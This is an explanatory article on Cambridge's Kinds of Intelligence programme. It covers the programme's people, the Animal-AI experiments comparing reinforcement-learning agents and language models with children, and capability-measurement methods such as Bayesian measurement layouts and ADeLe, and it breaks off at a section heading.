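# The Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge: its leaders, its experiments and their views on measuring AI

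## What is the Kinds of Intelligence programme, and who leads it?

Kinds of Intelligence is a research programme at the University of Cambridge that compares the minds of animals, humans and machines. The philosopher Marta Halina, the psychologist Lucy Cheke and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo have done the most to shape it. Its members are best known for the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which AI systems attempted tasks modelled on animal experiments, and for their arguments about how to test AI and interpret the scores.

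The programme belongs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge announced the Centre in December 2015, in *The future of intelligence*, after winning a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The grant was to last ten years, and the Centre opened in October 2016, according to Armstrong (2017), in *AI*. Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley are partners. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy says the Leverhulme Centre's mission is to make sure that humans "make the best of the opportunities of artificial intelligence". Much of the Leverhulme Centre's research concerns the effects of AI on society, while Kinds of Intelligence studies the more basic question of what intelligence is.

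People have no agreed definition of intelligence, yet they argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, the programme's web page, describes a plan to draw on the definitions that AI researchers have built from mathematical logic and theories of rationality. The programme would combine these with what biologists and psychologists have learned about how intelligence evolved and how it relates to brain size, processing speed and culture. The ultimate aim is "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid, so that people can predict AGI more accurately and judge its benefits and risks better.

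The group presented this agenda to machine-learning researchers in 2017, when Hernández-Orallo helped organise a Kinds of Intelligence symposium at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference. According to the TWIML AI Podcast's *Kinds of intelligence* (2018), the speakers discussed the main types of intelligence, including non-human ones, then better ways of testing them, and finally where research effort would most benefit society.

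### Romanes's cat and the self-driving car

The programme takes its method from comparative cognition, which uses controlled experiments to study how different species perceive, remember, learn and solve problems. Its members apply this method to AI systems. "We treat AI systems as another kingdom of species," Voudouris writes in *Cognitive psychology for AI evaluation*, a post based on a talk by the programme's team. They observe what a system does under varied conditions, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an AI model by its internal workings.

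It has long been difficult to study minds from the outside, mainly because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Voudouris illustrates this with a cat described by the Victorian naturalist George Romanes. The cat could open a door by jumping up, hanging from the handle by one forepaw, pressing the latch with the other and pushing off from the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood the mechanism. Romanes suggested that she was copying people she had watched. She might also have learned the trick by trial and error, or somebody might have trained her.

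All of these explanations fit what Romanes saw, and they predict different behaviour only when something changes. A cat that understands latches should be able to open a slightly different one, while a cat that imitates needs somebody to imitate. A cat that relies only on trial and error will probably fail to open a new design of door, and one that has learned to respond to the door's colour might fail if the door is repainted.

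So the experimenter changes the door to create a control, a version of the task that the animal can still solve with the ability in question but not with the shortcut. Psychologists have been inventing such controls for over a century, largely because they can't ask an animal how it did something. They can ask a chatbot, but its answer is also behaviour that needs explaining.

Voudouris gives an AI example with the same structure. Researchers told several language models a story in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn without looking inside, then asked what the character thinks is in the bag. Several models correctly answered chocolate, which looks like theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. But in control tests, adding irrelevant blank space to the prompt could change the answer, and when the bag was transparent, so that the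 character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. It would therefore have been a mistake to credit the models with theory of mind on the first result alone. Far stronger models have replaced these ones, which date from about 2023, but a stronger model's first result needs the same controls.

Language models also raise a problem that animals do not, because the materials of many psychological experiments are online and a model may have seen the test, or something very close to it, during training.

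The second idea is the difference between performance and capability. Performance is how well a system scores on a particular set of tasks. A capability is an underlying property of the system that explains its success or failure across many tasks, including new ones. AI developers often report performance and call it capability. Hernández-Orallo applies the distinction strictly, even to his own publications. With a great many others, he co-wrote the paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Its subtitle refers to quantifying the models' capabilities, but he notes on his web page, *José Hernández-Orallo*, that "we do not measure capabilities (only performance) there despite the title".

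Voudouris uses the example of a self-driving car to explain how to infer capability from performance. Engineers have tested the car on many roads, some with more bends than others, on days with more or less fog. If it completes 70% of the drives, that figure reflects the weather as well as the car, and it would fall in a foggier month. But if the engineers also recorded how foggy and how winding each drive was, they can estimate separately how much fog and how many bends the car can handle. For example, if it handles every winding road on clear days but fails on straight roads in thick fog, it has trouble seeing but steers well. The engineers can use the two estimates to explain a past failure and to predict how the car will do on a foggy mountain pass where nobody has tested it.

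The programme calls the fog and the bends "demands". A demand is how much of a given capability a task requires. Ability-oriented evaluation is testing designed to reveal a capability in this way. Historically, most AI testing has instead measured performance on a particular task. When a program plays chess, for example, the result shows how good it is at chess.

This approach assumes that an AI system's successes and failures can be explained by a manageable number of abilities. That assumption seems fairly safe for animals that share an evolutionary history with humans, but it is less safe for AI. Voudouris stresses that different systems can solve the same task in different ways, and that this is clearest in AI.

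### Projects and funders

The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a philanthropic funder of research, paid for the early work, according to Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science. Other funders joined later for particular projects. The main ones are:

- **Animal-AI** (competition in 2019, software now in its third version): a simulated 3D arena for giving AI agents tasks from animal research.
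- **RECOG-AI** (2021–2023, with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency): a framework and benchmarks for measuring the capabilities of AI systems.
- **Creative Intelligence** (Templeton World Charity Foundation): an account of creativity, under Halina's leadership, that covers animals and machines without making humans the standard.
- **Consciousness and Intelligence**: the nature and function of consciousness in humans, animals and AI.
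- **The Atlas of Intelligences**: a single guide to research on minds of all sorts, from humans and hagfish to bee colonies.
- **Future of Skills**: a comparison of what AI systems can do with what human jobs require.
- **Data Science Benchmark for LLM Agents** (Open Philanthropy, more than half finished by July 2026): tests for language models that carry out work on their own.
- **AgentGuard** (with Microsoft Research Asia): a new project that Hernández-Orallo listed in July 2026.

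Experiments on animals and very young children require no language from the subject. Animal-AI depends on this, because it lets researchers give the same tasks to agents that have no language. Many of those agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for the results of its actions, much as a trainer rewards a dog.

The programme's focus has moved from agents in simulated arenas to language models and the work people might hand over to them. Its most prominent recent publication is a 2026 *Nature* study on predicting how AI systems will perform on unfamiliar tasks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reported that Cambridge led the study, with co-authors from Microsoft, the Educational Testing Service and several other universities.

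### Who has directed it

Halina directed the programme in its early years, followed by Cheke. The OECD's *Lucy Cheke*, a speaker's biography from 2021, describes her as having "recently become director", and the OECD still gave her that title in 2022. The philosopher Henry Shevlin came next, and his CV, *Henry Shevlin* (2026), dates his directorship from April 2023 to June 2026.

He shared the post for at least part of that time. In September 2025 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed Shevlin and the computer scientist John Burden as co-directors, with Halina as a senior research fellow and Cheke as an associate fellow. Shevlin started as a philosopher at Google DeepMind in May 2026, and his directorship ended the following month. He kept a part-time role in Cambridge, as Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* had reported in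 April that he would. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's page *John Burden* still described Burden as co-director in February 2026, so he is presumably now in charge, alone or with a new colleague.

So none of the three best-known people holds the director's title today, although as late as July 2026 Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science still had an old staff list online that named Halina as programme director. Hernández-Orallo is "Director of Research" at the Centre, but at Cambridge that is a grade equivalent to full professor, as ai@cam's *Stephen Cave* shows. Cave has the same grade and is the Centre's academic director. The Centre's executive director since 2026 is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

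Cheke and Hernández-Orallo together lead CAPAIBLE, a laboratory within the programme that draws up cognitive profiles of AI systems. Its projects include Animal-AI and Future of Skills, according to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Cognitive AI*.

### The people

Marta Halina is an associate professor in the philosophy of cognitive science. She took her doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2013, held a fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, and came to Cambridge in 2014. She studies the minds of other animals and, equally, how scientists reason about them. She has worked on ape gestures and on "mindreading", the question of whether animals grasp what others see, want or believe. As with Romanes's cat, the problem is to tell whether a chimpanzee knows what its rival can see or has learned what rivals usually do next. In a 2018 paper with William Bausman, she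 argued that comparative psychologists should not label the simpler hypothesis the "null" and accept it until somebody refutes it. A year later, she and Shevlin warned in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about applying rich psychological terms to AI.

Lucy Cheke is a professor of experimental psychology who began in animal cognition. She specialises in adapting tasks built for one species to another. Food-storing birds can remember what they hid, where and when, and psychologists built a memory test around that ability. Cheke adapted the test for people and found it promising for detecting problems with episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, in ageing and obesity. In the Aesop's Fable task, a rook drops stones into a tube of water to raise a floating treat. Cheke used a version with children to separate two influences on learning: whether an action brings a reward, and whether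 the child can see how it works. She brought to the programme her experience of making tests comparable across very different subjects, and an interest in what her OECD biography calls the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance". Two subjects with the same total may have failed different items, and those failures are often the informative part of the results.

José Hernández-Orallo came to the same problem from computer science. He studied computing and then logic and philosophy of science in Valencia, and is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València, now on partial leave. He had been working on the measurement of machine intelligence for years when his connection with the Centre began with a sabbatical there in 2017–2018. According to the Cambridge Blog's *Jose Hernandez-Orallo*, he pioneered AI tests based on algorithmic information theory. That theory measures how complex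 something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which allows a tester to grade the difficulty of a problem without first seeing how humans do on it. His book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017) sets out a common approach to evaluating natural and artificial intelligence and won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers. He also sits on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office and signed the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

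Shevlin works mainly on consciousness and on whether machines could have moral status. He joined the Centre in 2017 after a doctorate at the City University of New York. Burden has a doctorate in computer science from York and a background in reinforcement learning. He is the group's bluntest critic of AI evaluation. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), he calls the prevailing methods "fundamentally inadequate", thinks they make AI more dangerous, and recommends the cognitive sciences as a model for reform.

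Two members of the early team worked at Imperial College London. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics there and a scientist at DeepMind, led Imperial's side of the collaboration. Matthew Crosby, a postdoctoral researcher, developed the Animal-AI tests with Cheke, Halina and others.

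## What did the Animal-AI experiments find?

In the Animal-AI experiments, the better reinforcement-learning agents collected food in open space about as well as children did. They mostly failed when the food was behind a barrier, out of sight or reachable only with a tool. Three language models from 2024 did no better, and nobody appears to have published a test of newer ones in the same arena. It is still unclear whether the simulated tasks measure the same abilities as the animal experiments they are based on, partly because the studies include no animals.

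### The arena and two of its tasks

The Animal-AI Environment is a square, walled arena, 40 units along each side, that runs on the Unity game engine. The agent is a ball one unit across. It sees the arena from its own position as a grid of coloured pixels, and it can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Food is also represented by coloured balls. Yellow and green balls both add points, but a green one also ends the trial. Touching a red ball or a patch of red floor ends the trial in failure. The agent loses points over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, much as experimenters motivate an animal by withholding food before a test. The experimenter adds walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks to the arena, and sets the number of points needed to pass.

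In a typical detour task, a transparent wall stands between the agent and its food, a green ball. The agent can see the food from the start, but it hits the wall if it drives straight ahead. To reach the food, it has to resist the direct route and first move further away to get around the end of the wall. Researchers have given versions of this test to many animals, including dingoes.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes an object permanence task in which the agent cannot move at first. It watches a green ball drop behind a blue wall and can then move. By then nothing green is in view, so an agent that simply steers towards green has nothing to follow, while one that knows the ball still exists can look behind the wall. An agent that wanders about will sometimes bump into the ball, so experimenters add controls, such as a second wall that is too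 small to hide the ball. An agent that understands the situation should ignore that wall.

The organisers of the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics kept their tests secret because a reinforcement-learning agent can practise a task an enormous number of times. If it practises on the test itself, it may learn a sequence of moves that happens to work there without gaining the ability the test is meant to measure. People who study animals have the same worry, so they often count only an animal's first encounter with a new apparatus. Entrants received the arena and all the objects, and could build any training tasks they liked, but they learned little about the tests. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports that after submitting an agent, they found out only how many tests it had passed.

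### The 2019 competition

About 60 teams worked on their agents for four months. The organisers ran the agents on the Animal-AI Testbed, which has 300 tasks with three variants each, or 900 configurations. The tasks fall into 12 categories, nine of which have direct counterparts in animal research.

Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called "Trrrrr". He used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and put much of his effort into the training. He built practice arenas by hand, with some randomised features, trained the agent, watched how it behaved on his own tests, then adjusted the arenas or the rewards and trained it again. He added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps. This helped on some tests, but on at least one other, Trrrrr circled on a large ramp when it should have been looking for a ball that had dropped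 into a hole.

The organisers also ran a simple hand-coded program for comparison. It added up the coloured pixels on the left and right of its view, then moved towards food and away from anything harmful. The table gives the share of tests passed in five of the categories.

| Category | Hand-coded program | Best entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
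| Detours | 0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Object permanence | 0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Support and gravity | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |

The averages cover only entries that beat the program overall, so the typical entry did worse than these averages. The best entry may also differ from row to row.

The program scored zero on detours and object permanence, which is reassuring about the tests, since an agent that just heads for visible food should not pass them. The best entries did pass some, so they had learned something more than that. But one would expect an agent that really had the ability to solve every variant of a task, and the best entries rarely did so outside the introductory and maze categories.

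In the support and gravity tests, where food falls or rests on other objects, the average entry did worse than the crude program. Crosby and colleagues found out only by watching the agents that many failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view. The agents had probably trained mostly with food on the floor and had never learned that a green ball higher up was also food. So a low score in this category may have little to do with gravity, which is another example of the gap between performance and capability.

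### Fifty-two children and thirty AI entries

The organisers had assumed that people would find the tasks easy. To check, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of them into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. The researchers chose four tasks at random from each of the Testbed's ten levels, which they had arranged in order of difficulty from simple food retrieval to causal reasoning. The children first watched a two-minute video and practised with the controls. The researchers excluded children and AI entries that failed too many of the easiest tasks, which left 52 children and 30 entries to compare.

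On average, the children earned 60.5% of the available points and the AI entries 34.1%. The children did significantly better on every level except the two easiest of the ten, which involved collecting food in the open and choosing between visible rewards. The gap was widest on static obstacles, the level that includes detours. A randomly chosen AI entry would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time on that level, and about 5% of the time on object permanence. Trrrrr and the runner-up, "ironbar", each outscored only about a fifth of the children overall.

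Some individual failures are more informative than the averages. When food lay behind a transparent block, Trrrrr and ironbar both crashed into the block and kept pushing forwards. Trrrrr could get round a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but not when the agent started inside and the food was outside. Two other tasks required the agent to pass up a quick reward and wait for a better one. Ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed when the lights stayed on, but the results were reversed when the lights went off at intervals. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that neither agent had a general ability to delay gratification, and that each happened to suit one arrangement of the arena.

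The comparison between children and AI agents was uneven. Children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and home computers. They played unsupervised, so a parent may have helped or a browser may have crashed. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, from easy to hard, and the children could learn as they went, while the agents could not. The agents had an advantage in receiving their exact speed as numbers, which the children had to read off a display. This may explain why the top two agents beat the average child on some tasks where the lights went out.

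These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. The children also had extra time on the two easiest levels but gained no significant lead there, though practice would have helped them more towards the end. The entrants kept their designs and training private, which is a more serious limit. The study therefore shows how 30 particular agents did, but is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve.

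### Dreamer-v3, PPO and random action

The 2025 version of the arena added buttons, food dispensers and signs, and let players choose a hedgehog, panda or pig as their character. Its developers used it to test a standard PPO agent and Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that builds a predictive model of its surroundings and had done very well at Minecraft. The test was no longer secret, and both agents practised on one variant of every task in the Testbed before attempting all 900 configurations.

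Voudouris and colleagues calculated that Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, and a new hand-coded agent 27th. PPO would have placed 61st, one place below an agent that picked its actions at random.

Trrrrr and ironbar were themselves customised versions of PPO, so this result does not show that PPO is useless for such tasks. The agent that came 61st trained for 25 million steps and ironbar for only 20 million, so the amount of practice does not explain the difference either. The difference more likely came from the work that competitors put into customising their agents and designing what the agents practised on.

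A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. The developers built a version of the Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal presses a lever for food, with a button in place of the lever. PPO never learned to press the button when it started each trial at a random spot. The developers then trained it in stages, as an animal trainer might. They started it right in front of the button, where it would press the button by accident, and gradually moved it further away. PPO then solved some trials, but its scores were still not reliably better than chance. Dreamer-v3 could already do the task and improved significantly with the staged training.

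A separate line of studies tests object permanence. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of more than 12,000 tasks for this purpose. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares children with two agents, PPO and Dreamer-v3, on three kinds of object permanence task and a range of control tasks. The controls help show whether an agent that fails to fetch a hidden ball lacks object permanence or is just bad at getting round walls. The children did well on all the tasks, while the two agents had mixed results.

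### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on the same 40 tasks that the children had played. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script of commands, such as turning 90 degrees or going forward ten units. It could also write down its reasoning. The software carried out the script, then sent the model a new picture.

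The models managed some of the tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones. They did not beat the ten best entries from 2019 on any level, and they did worse than the children throughout. The researchers then added a worked example with pictures to the prompt and ran the first three levels again. The example made no clear difference overall, though GPT-4o improved on two of the three levels.

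This result is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have long since replaced all three models with much stronger ones, and the set-up limited how well the old ones could perform. A model saw nothing while its script was running, so it could turn right round without seeing food that had been beside it. Models often aimed slightly off, drove just past the food and had to turn back. To save money, the researchers also allowed at most 30 scripts per task, whereas the children and the 2019 agents could act continuously until time ran out. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have obscured the reasoning they wanted to measure.

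As of December 2026, there seems to be no newer test of language models in this arena. The closest recent evidence comes from other simulations and is mixed. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) presents nine classic rodent experiments as maps made of text characters. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents. It solved every trial of an eight-arm maze, which requires remembering where one has already been, while the best of the smaller open models solved 10% of them.

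However, the rodent figure comes from published studies of animals in real mazes, and the tasks are not always equivalent. In the Morris water maze, for instance, a rodent must learn the position of a platform it cannot see, but the text map marks the platform with a symbol. Bugaud also found that one model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on interface settings, such as how many moves it had to plan at once. This makes it more plausible that clumsy controls considerably lowered the 2024 models' scores.

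Acting in a simulated physical world still seems hard for current systems. *WorldLeague* (2026) compares 13 systems on a set of 60 simulated robot tasks, and the best, Claude Fable 5.2, achieved 13 of the goals. We can't infer from this how well Fable would fetch green balls from behind walls, which requires much simpler movements, though not always simpler reasoning.

### Do the tasks measure the same thing in a simulation?

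The case for Animal-AI is that it borrows tasks psychologists have spent decades refining on animals and children, so it seems to offer well-understood measures of particular abilities. Mecattaf and colleagues make this argument when they describe their materials as independently validated on humans and other animals. But most of that validation used physical objects in laboratories, so it applies to the simulated arena only if the simulated tasks make the same demands.

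For at least one kind of task, a poor score in the Animal-AI arena does not show that the subject lacks the ability being tested. In string-pulling experiments, the subject draws in an out-of-reach reward by pulling something attached to it. Human infants can do a horizontal version at about 42 weeks and gorilla infants at about 26 weeks, yet children aged 6 to 10 did poorly on both tasks of this type in the arena.

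Voudouris and colleagues, who reported the result, attribute it to the arena. The agent has no hands and cannot pull. To move the food, the player must either push a large hook while facing away from the food or reverse into the hook, which is too big to see whole. In many laboratory versions, the subject sees the reward come closer with each tug, and that feedback may be important to solving the problem.

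The children's results also raise a broader doubt, that the game may partly test skill at video games. Older children did not do significantly better than younger ones, although tests of cognitive development usually show large effects of age. A child's pattern of scores was instead associated with experience of video games played with a joystick. The absence of an age effect is consistent with the doubt, but it is weak evidence because the age groups were small, with only seven six-year-olds.

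The researchers reply that they ran the study with children to find out whether people could do the tasks. Each of the 40 tasks was passed by at least six children, so they are all possible, though harder than the organisers had supposed. The researchers also argue that putting children and AI agents in the same arena is fairer than comparing an AI agent's score in a simulation with a child's score in a laboratory. That is reasonable, but a fair comparison doesn't establish which ability the tasks measure.

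Another reply is in the design of the Testbed. An animal in an experiment can already move about and recognise objects, and it wants food, but none of this may be true of an AI agent. The introductory tasks check these basics separately, so that a tester can tell whether an agent failed because it reasoned badly or because it couldn't steer. The agents that overlooked food above them show why such checks are needed, and why they have to cover every basic skill that the harder tasks rely on. The programme has since moved towards larger sets of tests for a single ability, with more controls, and towards statistical methods for separating the abilities that a task requires.

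There is also an argument for keeping the tasks complicated. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) say in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* that most AI tests of object understanding examine one skill at a time, such as picking out an object's outline. The tester supplies everything else, which is the hard part. An agent in the arena starts from raw pixels and has to find the object, keep track of it and reach it. On this view, the mixture of demands is realistic, but it also makes failures harder to interpret.

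In a related experiment, reported in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated block towers. It learned to centre a crooked block on top of a tower almost perfectly, but failed when the block was on the floor beside the tower. The result was the same whether the model had learned by trial and error or from correct examples. Success on several unfamiliar variants is therefore much better evidence of an ability than success on one, as with Romanes's cat and the altered latch.

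The most direct check would be to test whether a species that solves the physical task also solves the simulated one. None of the studies described here did this. In 2022 Voudouris and colleagues called the work with children a stepping stone towards it, and proposed testing animals with joysticks, touchscreens, virtual reality or a real-life copy of the arena. The 2025 paper still describes the simple controls as suitable for primates, but reports no animal data. It cites a study in which chimpanzees found hidden fruit in a different virtual world, so the experiment looks feasible, at least with apes.

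## How do they propose to measure what an AI system can do?

The programme's researchers propose to rate how much each test question demands of several capabilities, then estimate a system's capabilities from the questions it gets right and wrong. Their first method needs an expert to model each kind of task. Its successor, ADeLe, uses a language model to rate the questions, so it can handle almost any written test. ADeLe predicts success on unfamiliar tests better than the alternatives its developers tried, but it still makes many errors. It also indicates that some popular benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest.

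The work grew out of dissatisfaction with average scores. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and developers usually report the percentage that a model answers correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition. That score does not help predict whether the model will solve a particular question, even one that is plainly very easy or very hard. It is also a poor guide to scores on other mathematics tests, and it does not explain the model's failures. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, a group of 16 that included Burden, Cheke, Shanahan and Hernández-Orallo, had already called for changes to how results are reported in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023).

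### Capability minus demand

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) turns the reasoning about the self-driving car into a statistical method. Its models, called "measurement layouts", specify which features make a task hard, which capabilities those features require, and how the two combine to produce success or failure.

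In the Animal-AI arena, for example, distant food demands navigation and small food demands good vision. For each capability, the method subtracts the demand from the agent's level and turns the difference into a probability with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The probability is 50% when capability equals demand, and it approaches 100% as capability pulls ahead. An agent that can't see gains nothing from steering well, so the method multiplies the two probabilities:

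chance of success = σ(navigation − navigation demand) × σ(vision − vision demand)

Suppose an agent passes tasks A and B but fails C and D. The last two columns give its chance of passing each task if it is a good navigator with poor vision (navigation 5, vision 2) or the reverse (navigation 2, vision 5).

| Task | Navigation demand | Vision demand | Result | Chance if good navigator | Chance if good vision |
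|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Pass | 72% | 72% |
| B | 4 | 1 | Pass | 53% | 12% |
| C | 1 | 4 | Fail | 12% | 53% |
| D | 4 | 4 | Fail | 9% | 9% |

Both profiles lead to the same expected average, 36%, so only the pattern of results can distinguish them. A good navigator would produce exactly these four results 31% of the time, and an agent with good vision only 3.6% of the time. If the two profiles seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now almost nine to one in favour of the good navigator. If the next task has a navigation demand of 3 and a vision demand of 0, the good navigator has a 78% chance of passing and the agent with good vision has a 27% chance.

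The real method weighs every combination of levels and allows for random error and a tendency to favour left or right. Burden and colleagues applied it to 68 agents from the 2019 competition, using 69 simple food-finding tasks. An agent called "Juohmaru" passed 54% of them and failed more often when the food was small, far away or behind it. "Sparklemotion" passed 36%, and its results showed much less of a pattern, so the method attributed more of them to random error. The researchers then hid a fifth of the tasks and predicted the results. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of tasks, predictions based on a task's layout were better than predictions based on the agent's average. Agents outside that range pass or fail nearly everything, so there is little variation to explain.

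Nobody knows the true capabilities of those entries, so the researchers split into two teams for a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on a large set of object permanence tasks. The other team saw only the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. It was especially good at finding the flaw in agents that understood hidden objects but had some other weakness.

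However, it did not detect the "fraudsters", agents that lacked object permanence but imitated it with tricks such as going to where they last saw the food. It also misjudged an agent that had object permanence only for objects under cups, because the layout did not include the type of task. The method can only support explanations that somebody has included, so it still depends on the sort of controls that would settle the case of Romanes's cat.

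The method also takes a lot of work, because each layout requires detailed knowledge of the tasks and a carefully varied set of tests. A layout built for tasks with ramps and hidden food can't be used for a law exam.

### ADeLe: 18 scales for written tests

ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels" (Microsoft, *ADeLe*), extends the idea to written questions of any kind. Cheke, Burden and Hernández-Orallo helped develop the method, which the 2026 *Nature* study uses.

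The method rates each question on 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Eleven of the scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more thought or knowledge. "Volume" reflects how long the question takes. Ten easy sums, for example, are harder to get all right than one, but need no better arithmetic. "Atypicality" reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, since a model may have memorised a common one. A separate figure shows how hard the answer is to guess, for example 75% for a question with four options.

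Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes every level and gives three sample questions for it. The rubric for quantitative reasoning covers work with "quantities, numbers, and numerical relationships". A story about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved would rate 0 on this scale. In their supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) list a level 3 problem about the distance between the centres of two triangles and a level 5 problem about whether some polynomial in three variables can separate the perfect squares from all other positive integers.

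With each step up the scale, one is supposed to have to ask ten times as many people to be 95% sure of at least one correct answer, which means about 1,000 people at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4. At least one of the developers' own examples fits this badly. They suggest that the Sally and Anne story might rate 4 for modelling other minds, yet most five-year-olds get it right.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they keep only the questions that place no higher demand on anything else. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3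 in natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, and more of the easier ones.

The same example shows how an ability differs from an average. Llama answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same.

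The 18 abilities make up a model's profile. Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and quantities, as one would expect, but also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Only about 300 questions involve modelling other minds, so that result is tentative.

### How well it predicts

The researchers train a separate program for each language model to estimate, from a question's ratings, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared these programs with one that uses word embeddings, which represent the question's words as numbers, and with a smaller Llama model that they had trained to predict success from the full text.

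The first figure in each cell below is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure in brackets is the calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the better ones.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
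|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe ranks questions no better than the trained Llama, but its probabilities are more accurate and its predictor takes four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. Its lead over Llama grows as the questions become less familiar. Even so, about a quarter of the time on a new benchmark, it would give a higher chance of success to a question the AI system gets wrong than to one it gets right.

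Two comparisons in the supplement make the 18 scales look less essential for prediction. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a predictor using only that rating scored about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. A predictor given only a question's volume, atypicality and guessability scored 0.70 on new tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. So much of a model's success is predictable without reference to reasoning or knowledge. The full set of scales predicts better, but its main advantage over a difficulty rating is that it gives a reason for the prediction.

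### Can a model that scores 13% reason?

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark measures. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that demand different levels of it, from low to high, and should demand little else. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks fail one of these conditions. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logic, also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they would barely register an improvement.

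This helps with the long-running argument over whether language models can reason. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family solved 61.8% of the easier questions and 13.3% of the harder ones. Someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. According to the ratings, the easier questions mostly need reasoning at about level 3, and the harder ones are more often at level 4. The scores differ so much because the model's ability lies in that range, where its success rate falls most steeply as demand rises. Zhou and colleagues therefore want to ask how much a model can reason instead of whether it can.

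RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one set of questions with numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its creators took the lower scores on proofs as a sign of weak mathematical reasoning. But the proofs require a similar level of reasoning to the numerical questions and a noticeably higher level of written expression, and they are graded differently, so a model could do badly on them for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

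### Can one trust the ratings?

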